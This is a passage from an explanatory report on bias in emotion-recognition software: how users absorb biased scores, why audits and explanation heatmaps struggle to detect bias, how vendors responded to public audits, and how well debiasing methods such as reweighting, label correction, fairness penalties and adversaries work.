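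Rhue explains the difference by noting that a person has a true age but no true beauty score, so raters rely more on the score they see when judging beauty. Emotion falls between the two, because a person does feel something but an observer usually cannot check what. Emotion scores may therefore influence people much as beauty scores do.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on a stereotype that people already held. The 782 participants looked at faces of young white men and women and picked the character traits that fitted their first impression. Earlier raters had scored how strongly each trait was associated with men or with women. Without advice, participants tended to pick stereotypically male traits for men and stereotypically female traits for women. They then judged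 new faces with recommendations they believed came from an AI analysing each face.

The researchers had chosen the recommended traits in advance. Two experiments highlighted these traits, and the other two used short character descriptions that GPT-3.5 had written around them. Recommendations that matched the stereotype made participants' choices more stereotyped, while those that contradicted it led participants to pick more stereotypically female traits for men than for women. Neutral descriptions removed the bias in one experiment but not in the next, where GPT-3.5 had more freedom over its wording and participants picked the neutral traits less often.

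Allan and colleagues conclude that advice confirming a stereotype generally spreads more easily than advice challenging it. In their second experiment, participants' choices showed 46% of the bias in recommendations that matched the stereotype, but only 29% of the bias in recommendations that contradicted it. Part of that difference may arise because participants already favoured the stereotype, so equal shifts in either direction would leave them further from neutral on the stereotypical side.

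Participants could see the recommendations while they chose, so these experiments show how people use advice, but not whether their own judgment changes afterwards. The experiments also concerned character traits, not emotions. Even so, the reversal shows that the software's bias can outweigh the user's. The choice of system might therefore make a prejudiced manager's decisions fairer or a fair manager's decisions worse.

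### From the user back to the model

A company could retrain its software on its reviewers' judgments, and any bias they had learned from the software would then return to it. Glickman and Sharot went round this loop only once, but their figures give a rough condition for the bias to grow. Let L be how far people's answers depart from the correct 50%, k the factor by which the network multiplies that bias, and a the share of the network's bias that its users take on. After one round, the users' bias is

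L_new = a × k × L

The bias grows if a × k is greater than 1. In the experiment, the network turned a bias of 3.1 points into 15.3, so k was about 5. Its users' first answers were 6.3 points from 50% on average, so a was about 6.3 / 15.3, or 0.41. The product is about 2, so the bias would double in the next round if a and k stayed the same. They could not stay the same indefinitely, because a network cannot answer "more sad" more than 100% of the time.

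When the labels were correct except for a 3-point bias, the network did not amplify that bias. In this case k is 1, and the bias would shrink to 41% of its size in each round. Whether the loop amplifies or dampens a bias therefore depends heavily on how noisy the labels are, and emotion labels are often noisy because raters disagree.

### Human review as a safeguard

Rhue later tested whether people can correct commercial emotion software if they know about its faults. In *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency*, human labellers saw the software's scores along with measures of how fair those scores were. Their labels could still shift towards the scores, though less so when the emotion was easy to recognise. Rhue found no evidence that the fairness information made them selectively distrust the scores, which they would need to do to offset the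 software's bias. Some results suggest that the information made their labels fit the expressions less well.

Selective distrust is necessary because a reviewer who treats every score alike leaves the relative gap between groups unchanged. In the invented audit near the start, software wrongly reported anger in 5% of calm people in group A and 15% in group B. Suppose that a reviewer checks everyone the software calls angry. Alone, the reviewer would see anger in 5% of these calm people, but gives way to the software in a third of disagreements. The reviewer then confirms

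0.05 + 0.95 × 1/3 ≈ 37%

of the false reports. That leaves 1.8% of calm people in group A and 5.5% in group B wrongly labelled angry. Review has removed most of the errors, but calm people in group B are still three times as likely to suffer one. If the reviewer confirmed 90% of the reports, 4.5% and 13.5% would remain, and the review would achieve almost nothing.

Studies of hiring suggest that people can rely heavily on biased AI. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen applicants with simulated AI that favoured some races. Participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the qualified candidates had equal credentials, so following the AI did not lower the quality of participants' choices. Gaudeul,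 Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found them as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that the fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it. In these experiments, the choice of software improved fairness more than human oversight did.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that, on a real recruitment platform, recruiters' lists of candidates were fairer by gender than those the AI produced alone, and that more deliberation by people led to fairer results. This supports giving reviewers time, and perhaps having them look at the candidates before they see any score.

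Warnings also help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had students classify fictitious tissue samples with help from a simulated, biased AI, then continue without it. Those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its mistakes, and picked up less of its bias, than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias worked too. But in a further experiment, people with AI help still made more errors than people without it, despite the protection a warning gave. Each sample had a clear right answer, determined by the colour of most of its cells. A manager reviewing emotion scores seldom finds out what the employee felt, and so has less chance of noticing that the software is wrong.

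An employer could require reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the score. That stops them from copying the score for that recording, but Glickman and Sharot's participants worked in this order and their first answers still became more biased. The employer would also need reviewers who never use the software to judge the same recordings, and would have to compare their judgments with those of regular users for each group. Otherwise, if a reviewer agreed with the software more often each month, the employer could mistake this for proof that the scores are accurate when the reviewer has only learned the software's bias.

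## Why the bias is hard to detect

A reviewer who has absorbed the software's bias may struggle to notice it. Outsiders have not absorbed it, but the software is often opaque to them, meaning that the people a score affects, or the people checking it, cannot see how the software produced it. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016): companies and governments keep systems secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to understand them, and learned models are so complex that even specialists cannot follow them. Each needs a different remedy. If a court orders a company to release its code, a nurse who cannot read code still won't understand the system, and the model may be too complex for an engineer to follow.

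### Secrecy at Kaiser and in a European border project

Kaiser Permanente, which had tested software that scored its advice nurses' empathy and tone, declined to give The Markup a list of its AI systems. A spokesperson said it withholds specifics about internal technology "for security and operational reasons". Kaiser also would not say whether it had told patients about the scoring. Its contract with the California Nurses Association provides for notice of new technology, but the union says nurses sometimes aren't told, so it asks members to report new systems and tries to keep its own count.

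Nurses in that position can hardly begin to check for bias, because comparing scores for nurses with different accents requires knowing that the software exists, which product it is and which calls it scored. Security is a good reason to withhold the details of a network, but a weaker one to withhold an empathy tool's name or its error rates by group, which would be of little use to an intruder.

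More is known about iBorderCtrl, an EU research project on a "video lie detector", because Patrick Breyer, a German civil liberties activist and Pirate Party politician, sued. According to his own account, *iBorderCtrl*, the EU provided €4.5 million for a prototype. Travellers would answer standard questions in front of a webcam at home, and software would judge from their facial expressions and behaviour whether they were telling the truth. Deception is not an emotion, but the software relied on the same kind of evidence as affect recognition. Breyer asked the European Research Executive Agency, which had awarded the grant, for the project's documents. In January 2019 the agency released some and withheld the rest, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the project's members.

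The EU's General Court annulled part of that decision in December 2021. The Court of Justice of the European Union explains in its January 2022 case-law digest that the agency had failed to deal with part of the request, and that marking a document confidential was not enough to keep it secret. The agency could not withhold passages on general questions that would arise whatever the system's design. But it could withhold assessments of this system's legal and ethical implications, because Breyer had not established an overriding public interest in them. Breyer says the material that stayed secret covers false positives and the risk of stigmatising groups.

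The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023, but De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, notes that the judges corrected the lower court on a point that matters for bias. The project's members had a duty to respect fundamental rights, but that duty was not grounds for presuming they had done so, and it could not justify withholding documents that would let the public check. The correction did not change the outcome, because the lower court's decision did not depend on the faulty argument.

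Breyer reports that the agency's lawyer defended the secrecy by arguing that the project was research and did not yet concern the technology's use. A prototype does not turn anyone away at a border, but scientists at Manchester Metropolitan University, a member of the project, had patented the technology and were selling it through a company. A public check that waited for the project to end might therefore have come after the first sales. ARTICLE 19 objected in *EU: Court denies full transparency about emotion recognition* that the General Court's reasoning postponed democratic oversight until the research was over.

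Even full disclosure would probably not have settled whether the detector was biased, because nobody had measured it. According to Patrick Breyer's *False incrimination and discrimination?*, he asked about false positives and group bias in 2020, and the responsible EU commissioner promised public research reports later that year. Breyer says the commissioner later had to admit that the project had not evaluated what share of people the software classed as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often for some groups.

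### What people notice when they can see the data

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) tested what ordinary people notice when nothing is hidden from them. They built 12 versions of a prototype facial expression classifier and showed them to 769 participants in three online experiments. In the first experiment, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces in both categories. The third had five conditions: happy white and sad Black faces, happy Black and sad white faces, all white faces, all Black faces, and faces whose race and emotion were unrelated.

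In three experiments reported in Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, researchers asked participants whether an AI system treated every racial group equally. Most noticed no bias in any of the experiments. They became suspicious mainly when they saw the system perform unequally, for example by classifying white people's expressions well and Black people's badly. Once they had seen such results, they relied on them and ignored the training data. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to identify the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

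Sundar concludes that people failed to recognise the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face". Participants' answers to the question about equal treatment don't quite establish that. A participant might have seen that the sad faces were Black without knowing that a model learns from such patterns, which would be a lack of technical knowledge in Burrell's sense. The finding about Black participants also rests on fairly small groups, since an average of about 64 people saw each version of the prototype and only some of them were Black.

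Publishing training images would do little for most job applicants, though a researcher could use them to calculate how strongly group and emotion are linked. Publishing error rates by group would probably be more useful, because participants in the laboratory did respond to unequal results. But they could see how the software treated both groups, while an employee usually sees only one person's scores. In *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*, Chen told Elon University that she often realises a system is biased only after it has failed to recognise her own face or speech.

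Simplifying an explanation doesn't necessarily help people judge a system. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which students considered equally biased decisions fairer when they were explained with a simple decision tree than with a complex model.

### A rule that nobody wrote

Bias can be hard to detect even for engineers with full access to a model, because the rule it has learned is spread over millions of numerical weights. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes networks that were trained to detect smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and consistently classified people wearing neckties as not smiling. Neckties in CelebA are strongly associated with men, so the networks could use them as a stand-in for gender. The researchers had both the photographs and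 the networks, but they still describe detecting this rule as a challenge in itself. An employer who used a similar model in video interviews might mark down applicants for wearing neckties.

The iBorderCtrl detector was also a learned model. According to Breyer, its developers say they don't know what it treats as signs of deception. If so, even a court order to release every document would not have revealed how it made its judgments.

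### Why one wrong score reveals so little

The software in the invented audit near the start had false anger rates of 5% in group A and 15% in group B. Suppose it calls a calm employee from group B angry. She knows the score is wrong, but the software makes the same error with people in group A. To suspect bias, she would need to know how it scored equally calm colleagues from group A. Rhue could show a gap between two smiling basketball players only because both men's scores were available.

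People can't reliably detect the bias by comparing a few scores. If ten calm people from each group compared one score each, group B would have no more false reports than group A about 36% of the time. A long record of one person's scores doesn't establish bias either. An employee who finds that the software wrongly flags 15% of her calls learns something about how it handles her voice, but the cause might be hoarseness or a poor headset rather than her group.

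An auditor needs enough people to tell a pattern from chance. A standard approximation for the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For rates of 5% and 15%, this gives

7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01 ≈ 137

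so the auditor needs about 140 calm people from each group. Smaller gaps require far more.

| False anger rate, group A | False anger rate, group B | Calm people needed from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 7% | about 2,200 |

If an audit requires 140 people per group, an employer auditing its own staff would need about 2,800 employees to include enough people from a group that makes up 5% of the workforce. Testing six emotions instead of one raises the requirement to about 210 people per group if the auditor uses a stricter significance level to account for six chances of a false alarm.

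Scoring several clips of the same person helps less than scoring the same number of clips from different people, because software that misreads someone once is likely to misread them again. If m clips come from each person and the errors on one person's clips have a correlation of ρ, the auditor needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many clips as if each came from a different person. With ten clips per person and a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.7 times as many, so an audit that needs 140 clips per group from 140 people would need about 520 from 52 people. Ten clips from each of 14 people would be much weaker evidence, even though they also total 140.

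### Obstacles to an audit

The calculation assumes that the auditor knows who is calm. Auditors can't measure felt emotion directly, and observers' labels may contain the bias the audit is meant to find. Chen and Joo instead checked labels against action units, which are coded facial movements, but the software that detected raised cheeks had F1 scores of only 0.61 for men and 0.60 for women. That is about four errors, either misses or false detections, for every three correct detections. Such a benchmark can still reveal a large gap between groups, but it may hide or distort a small one.

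An auditor can avoid part of this problem by changing only the person's apparent group and checking whether the score changes. Researchers have done this with computer-generated faces.

The auditor also has to know which group each person belongs to. Vendors and employers may not record race or disability, and collecting such data may need legal permission. For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues took celebrities' ethnicity from fan websites and checked their approximate skin type by eye. An auditor can't do this for a call centre's staff.

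Software can estimate race or gender, but *Faces of Fairness* (2025) warns that its errors may be related to the traits under study, particularly race. Even unrelated errors can hide a gap when one group is small. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 calm people belong to group B and the rest to group A, and that the software puts 10% of each group in the wrong one. It will assign 180 people to group B, and half of them will belong to group A. If the system wrongly reads anger in 15% of group B and 5% of group A, the measured rates will be 10% and 5.1%, so a gap of 10 percentage points will look like one of about 5. The auditor would need more than three times as many people to detect it.

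Collecting better data on groups can harm the people an audit is supposed to protect. IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photographs whose licences allowed reuse. Raji and colleagues point out that neither the people who uploaded the photographs nor the people pictured had agreed to their use in a facial recognition dataset. Groups that are scarce in existing data are more exposed to this harm, because auditors and companies seek out their faces.

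Products also change or disappear. IBM, Microsoft and Face++ all released new versions of their gender classifiers within seven months of a critical audit, so the audit's figures no longer described the products on sale. Since IBM closed its facial recognition service in 2020, nobody can repeat the original test on it.

The last obstacle is getting access to the systems. Developers can buy services such as Amazon Rekognition directly, so an auditor can test them as an ordinary customer, but going beyond the advertised use may violate the vendor's terms of service or the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Vendors sell call centre and interview software mainly to employers, so an outsider usually needs an employer's cooperation to test it, and the employer may not want to know the result. This difference in access probably helps explain why independent audits of facial services are much easier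 to find than audits of commercial voice products.

### Do heatmaps reveal group bias?

Explanation methods might overcome some of these obstacles by showing what a model responds to. A saliency map colours each pixel of a photograph by how much the model's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, another common method, works with larger regions. It takes the patterns found by the network's last image-processing layer, weights each one by its influence on the score for the chosen emotion, and shows where the most influential ones are.

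*TrustSkin* (2025) applied Grad-CAM to sample faces with light, medium and dark skin to see whether a model relied on the same features across skin tones. The paper treats this as a qualitative check, and a few sample faces cannot establish a difference between groups. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025), a study of age bias, was more systematic. It computed a saliency map for every test image, aligned the maps to a standard face and averaged them to get one heatmap per expression.

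Averaging saliency maps across many faces can expose a bias. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) used this kind of averaging to show that gender classifiers relied on eye make-up. Eye make-up shows up clearly on an averaged map because it is always in the same part of the face. Skin tone covers the whole face, so its influence may be spread too thinly to see.

Two groups can also have identical maps and still get different scores. Suppose that a model calculates

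anger = 0.8 × brow + 0.1 × skin

where "brow" measures how far the brows are lowered and "skin" how dark the skin is, both from 0 to 1. The sensitivities are 0.8 and 0.1 for every face, so a saliency map highlights the brows equally in light and dark faces. But if two people hold their brows the same way, and their skin values are 0.1 and 0.9, the darker-skinned person scores 0.08 higher. With a threshold of 0.50, scores of 0.45 and 0.53 would put only that person above it. An auditor who compared the two heatmaps would conclude that the model treated both people alike. Real networks are not this simple, but they can have the same fault, because a heatmap shows where a model is sensitive and not how high it scores each group.

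Auditors also tend to find only the biases they are looking for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanation methods often confirm a misleading cue that someone already suspects, but often fail to identify an unexpected one. An auditor who already suspects that neckties affect a model's smile detection can test this more simply by comparing how often the model misses smiles in people with and without ties, or by editing the ties out of the photographs and checking whether the scores change.

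An explanation can even conceal a bias. The survey *Fairness of Explanations* describes a study of software that predicted reoffending. The researchers manipulated SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, so that race appeared to matter less, although the software still discriminated. The survey also cites evidence that Grad-CAM heatmaps were less focused for men than for women, and less accurate in showing which features distinguished the classes. Heatmaps may therefore help an engineer find the cause of a known gap, but error rates by group are a much better way to detect one.

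### Did public audits lead vendors to improve?

The best-known test of whether public audits lead to improvement concerns software that classifies people as male or female. In May 2017, the *Gender Shades* audit tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on photographs of parliamentarians and found that the products made most of their errors on darker-skinned women. The auditors sent the results to the companies in December and named the companies publicly in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test that August and added Amazon and Kairos.

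The table gives the difference in error rate between the groups each product served worst and best, in percentage points.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |

All three audited companies had narrowed their gaps, mainly by making fewer errors on darker-skinned women. According to Communications of the ACM, the study doesn't prove that the first audit caused this. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so it is unknown whether they too had improved. Still, the audit probably had some effect, given the timing and that IBM and Microsoft referred to it when they released their updates. The results also show that vendors could reduce the gaps within months.

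A vendor's own figures may not show how far it has improved. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Rhue found Microsoft's racial gap on ambiguous faces, so an emotion product could look similarly fair if its vendor left those faces out.

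Raji and colleagues then checked whether the improvement extended to other tasks. In October 2019 they tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which earlier audits had not covered. They chose 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin, and used ten smiling and ten unsmiling photographs of each. The gaps below are again the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served groups.

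| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Smiling | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |

Microsoft and Amazon had both faced public audits of gender classification. They had almost no gap left on that task but still had large gaps on age classification. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public. An audit of gender classification may therefore do little to reduce bias in emotion scores, even those from the same company.

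Smile detection is the task closest to affect recognition. Clarifai's software showed only a small gap on this task, but it was right just 56% of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time, so the small gap is not evidence of fairness. Amazon's software was right 94% of the time, but it was nine points more accurate for women than for men. That gap is probably real, though the test included only 40 people of each gender. With so few people, Microsoft's gender gap of 4.5 points could easily be due to chance. Amazon's accuracy differed by less than one point between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, so an audit that compared only skin types would have missed Amazon's largest gap.

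## What technical corrections achieve

Vendors narrowed their gaps in gender classification within months of a public audit. Emotion scores are harder to correct because a developer who wants equal errors across groups has to know which scores are wrong, and the labels usually used to judge them may themselves be biased. Developers can intervene at five points, listed here in the order they occur.

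| Correction | What changes | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalance or reweight the data | How much each group counts within each emotion | Usually the group of each training example |
| Correct the labels | The labels, or how closely the model follows them | A standard other than the raters' judgment, such as action units |
| Change the training objective | The penalty that the model learns to minimise | Usually the group of each training example |
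| Remove group information | The features the model uses | The group of each training example |
| Adjust the outputs | The thresholds applied to finished scores | The group of every person scored, and labelled examples from each group |

### Rebalancing the data

The simplest correction discards examples until the groups are balanced. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues found in *Less can be more* (2024) that an imbalance within an emotion affects the trained model much more than an imbalance in the overall totals, so balancing the totals isn't enough. Most of AffectNet's angry faces are men's, so cutting every emotion to equal numbers of women and men would keep 83% of the images but only 56% of the angry ones.

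Training data may not need to be perfectly balanced. *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (2022) describes models trained on versions of another face dataset, FER+, that had different proportions of women and men for certain emotions. The worst skew produced recognition gaps of up to 29% between women and men, but a mild skew had no visible effect.

Reweighting keeps every example and makes the rarer ones count for more. If a dataset has 12 clips of angry women and 240 of angry men, each woman's clip has to count 20 times as much as each man's for the genders to have equal influence. The model still trains on only 12 clips of angry women, and any quirk in those recordings also counts 20 times as much.

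*CO-VADA* (2025) tries to add variety by converting voices, and it needs no group labels for training. It has five steps:

1. Train an emotion classifier and stop when it is only moderately accurate. By then it has mostly learned the commonest patterns, which may include links between a type of voice and an emotion.
2. Measure how far the classifier's prediction for each clip is from the label.
3. Within each emotion, split the clips into an easy half and a hard half. The hard half is more likely to contain speakers who are unusual for that emotion.
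4. Pair easy and hard clips at random, and use voice conversion software to give each easy clip the voice of its hard partner. The words and emotional delivery should survive, so the new clip keeps the easy clip's label.
5. Add the converted clips to the original data and train a new classifier.

The researchers tested this on CREMA-D, the collection of acted speech, after skewing its training data so that one gender outnumbered the other by about 20 to 1 in each emotion. They also tested parts of the method separately. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each emotion. The gaps are differences between women and men on a scale from 0 to 1.

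| Version | Macro F1 | True positive rate gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.651 | 0.278 | 0.103 |
| Extra weight for hard clips, no conversion | 0.659 | 0.259 | 0.097 |
| Conversion between random pairs | 0.652 | 0.240 | 0.088 |
| Full method | 0.653 | 0.233 | 0.082 |

The full method did not reduce accuracy, but it left 84% of the true positive rate gap in place. Converting random pairs achieved most of the reduction, so sorting the clips first added little. For anger, the true positive rate gap hardly moved (0.277 to 0.270) and the demographic parity gap rose slightly (0.097 to 0.104), so an employer that acts on anger scores would have gained almost nothing.

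So much of the gap may have remained because the converted clips did little to correct the imbalance in the training data. In one split, men spoke 240 of the 252 angry clips. Even if all 12 women's clips fell in the hard half, they would supply fewer than 10% of the converted voices. Adding 252 converted clips would then raise the share of angry clips in women's voices from 5% to at most 7%.

### Correcting the labels

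Balanced data can still have biased labels. Chen and Joo first tried relabelling faces, which nearly closed the gender gap in their classifier's "happy" output. For each combination of raised or unraised cheeks and lip corners, they calculated the overall share of faces labelled happy. They then switched the labels of randomly chosen "unhappy" men and "happy" women until both genders matched that share. This deliberately makes some labels wrong, and Chen and Joo warn that training on altered labels may have legal implications.

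Their preferred method leaves the labels alone and uses action units to guide training. The software takes three faces at a time. Faces X_i and X_j show the same action units, and face X_k shows different ones. If f(X) stands for the features the network computes from a face, the added penalty is

L_trp = Σ max(0, ‖f(X_i) − f(X_j)‖² − ‖f(X_i) − f(X_k)‖² + α)

The penalty disappears once the face with different movements is further from X_i than the matching face is, by at least α. Suppose α is 0.2 and a man and a woman have the same smile, but the squared distance between their features is 0.9, while a neutral face is only 0.5 from the man's. The penalty is 0.9 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. If training changes the distances to 0.2 and 0.8, the penalty falls to zero.

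The network minimises this together with the ordinary penalty for mismatching the labels:

L = L_labels + λ L_trp

If raters label a woman's smile happy and a man's identical smile not happy, the first term of the loss trains the model to separate the two faces, while the second trains it to treat them as similar. The weight λ controls how far the model can depart from the raters' labels. The method requires an action unit detector but no gender labels during training.

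Chen and Joo tested the action unit penalty on the same Chicago portraits as the relabelling. Without correction, a ResNet-50 network classified women as happy more often than men, by 5.9 percentage points. The penalty reduced this gap to 0.6 points. In a smaller network trained on less data, it reduced the gap from 7.9 points to 2.8. Four existing methods, some of them designed for unbalanced data, left between 49% and 129% of the original gap in the ResNet-50 network, which means one of them widened it.

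Results varied across the five training runs (the 0.6 figure has a spread of 2.0 points), and the comparison doesn't include accuracy. The action unit detector's errors also carry over into the correction. The correction replaces the raters' standard with one based on facial movements, which doesn't make the score a better measure of what people felt.

### Changing the training objective

Other penalties target the gap between groups directly. Pang and colleagues, who measured gender gaps in general-purpose speech models, designed one called ERM-MinMaxGAP and used it to train Qwen2-Audio further on dialogue from *Friends* in English, German and Japanese. For each language ℓ, the software calculates the model's average loss, its penalty for mismatching the labels, separately for women and men. The gap is

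Δ_ℓ = |L_ℓ,women − L_ℓ,men|

The software then squares the largest of the three gaps and adds it to L_ERM, the average loss over all examples:

L = L_ERM + λ (max_ℓ Δ_ℓ)²

If the gaps are 0.10 in English, 0.15 in German and 0.40 in Japanese, the penalty is 0.16λ. Only the largest gap, the Japanese one, counts, so the smaller gaps in the other two languages don't lower the penalty.

The weight λ starts at zero, which lets the model learn the task first. At each check on separate development data, the software updates it:

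λ_new = λ + 0.5 × (Δ_dev − 0.02), kept between 0 and 10

Here Δ_dev is the gap on the development data. A gap of 0.10 raises λ by 0.04.

The table compares this with ordinary further training and with a weight fixed at 10. Gaps are in percentage points, and the last column averages the gender gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate, accuracy and F1.

| Input and training | Accuracy | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap | Average gap |
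|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, ordinary | 46.1% | 11.3 | 2.6 | 4.97 |
| Speech, adaptive weight | 54.3% | 6.4 | 3.0 | 4.34 |
| Speech, weight of 10 | 28.8% | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.47 |
| Speech and transcript, ordinary | 54.8% | 9.5 | 2.0 | 3.42 |
| Speech and transcript, adaptive weight | 58.7% | 7.1 | 2.7 | 3.53 |
| Speech and transcript, weight of 10 | 31.0% | 3.1 | 0.7 | 2.52 |

Pang and colleagues report in their abstract that the method reduced the overall gap by 0.1 points without transcripts and 1.4 points with them. Those figures match the differences from GPT-4o mini audio, another company's model, not trained further on this data. The same model with ordinary training is the better baseline. Against that baseline, the adaptive penalty reduced the average gap by 0.63 points for speech alone and increased it slightly when the model also had a transcript. The researchers list a single random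 seed, so differences this small may be due to chance.

The gap in false positive rates widened in both settings. The penalty equalises average loss, and two groups can have the same average loss while the model makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The fixed weight of 10 shrank every gap in the table, but for speech alone it left the model less accurate than before any further training (28.8% against 33.3%).

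The penalty also requires a gender label for every speaker in the training data. Pang and colleagues assigned these labels by hand from video clips and cast lists, which a company with only call recordings doesn't have.

### Removing group information

Some developers try to remove information about a person's group from the features, so that the model can't base its predictions on group membership. They usually train a second network, called an adversary, to predict the group from the features, while training the main network to produce features that predict the emotion but don't let the adversary identify the group. This method requires group labels during training but not afterwards.

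In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, Xu, White and colleagues (2020) tested technical corrections on the RAF-DB dataset. They measured fairness by dividing accuracy for the worst-served group by accuracy for the best-served one. Across six combinations of gender and race, a standard network scored 76.7%. Adding cropped, rotated and mirrored copies of the images improved overall accuracy but lowered the fairness score to 74.8%. When they also removed information about gender, race and age, the score rose to 87.7%.

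About two thirds of that last rise came from lower accuracy for the best-served group. Accuracy for Black women, who had been served best, fell from 87.6% to 74.6%, while accuracy for Asian women, who had been served worst, rose from 65.6% to 69.0%. Only 7% of the 2,876 test images showed Black people, and Xu and colleagues caution that results for such small groups are unstable.

They also tried the opposite approach, giving the network each person's race, gender and age as extra inputs. That scored 85.3%. But the system then needs the same information about every person it assesses, so an employer would have to enter each applicant's race.

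Attempts to remove group information from a model's features are often only partly successful. Lin and colleagues note in their survey of speech technology that later tests can still recover a speaker's group from features meant to hide it. Removing this information can also take away something useful, such as a voice model's ability to allow for the usual pitch difference between women and men.

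### Adjusting the outputs

The last option leaves the model unchanged and changes the threshold for each group. An employer could do this with a product it bought, if the product reports scores and not only labels.

In the invented audit near the start, the software wrongly reported anger in 5% of calm people in group A and 15% in group B. It recognised anger in 80% of the angry people in group A and 90% in group B. Raising group B's threshold until only 5% of its calm members are flagged makes the false positive rates equal. If the scores of calm and angry people follow bell curves with the same spread, the software would then recognise about 75% of group B's angry members, which is 5 points below group A's rate instead of 10 points above it.

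The survey's examples of this correction come from other speech tasks. In speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker, researchers set separate thresholds for women, men and children of different ages. This reduced wrongful rejections in the groups that a shared threshold had penalised. In hiring, the correction may be illegal in the United States, where the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex.

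### Thirteen methods on the same data

Researchers usually test a new correction on data of their own choosing, which makes results hard to compare. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested 13 methods on the same two datasets, MSP-Podcast and CREMA-D, with two pretrained speech models, WavLM and XLSR. They skewed the gender ratio in the training data to 1:20 within each emotion and left the test data unchanged. The table shows some of the results for MSP-Podcast with WavLM.

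| Method | Gender labels needed | Macro F1 | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Discarding examples | Yes | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Reweighting | Yes | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Penalty on the gaps | Yes | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Training for the worst-served group | Yes | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
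| Adversary | Yes | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Low-variance regularisation | No | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

On the podcasts, reweighting more than halved the gap in true positive rates, matching the result of training on balanced data, but it lowered F1 by 0.06. On CREMA-D, it cut the gap from 0.28 to 0.17 without lowering F1. Training for the worst-served group, which focuses on whichever group has the highest loss and adjusts for small groups, narrowed the gap less on the podcasts. However, it narrowed the gap on both datasets with both speech models, and never lowered F1 by more than 0.03.

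The adversary nearly eliminated the demographic parity gap but made the other two gaps much worse. This can happen because a model can assign an emotion equally often to two groups while being accurate for only one of them. Suppose that 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men sound angry, and a model labels 50 of each group angry. If those labels include 45 of the angry women but only 25 of the angry men, the demographic parity gap is zero and the true positive rate gap is 40 percentage points.

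The researchers suggest that removing gender disrupts the relationships between emotions that occur together, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. The gender gap in F1 rose from 0.13 to 0.48 while overall F1 fell by only 0.04, so the model would have had to improve greatly for one gender as it got worse for the other.

None of the five methods that work without gender labels brought the true positive rate gap on the podcasts below 0.18 with WavLM. Low-variance regularisation, which pulls clips with the same emotion label closer together in the model's features, was among the better ones, but with XLSR it increased the gap from 0.18 to 0.25. A correction can also fail on new data, as the English reweighting largely did in Mandarin, so a developer has to test it again after changing the model or the speakers.

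### Correcting against biased labels

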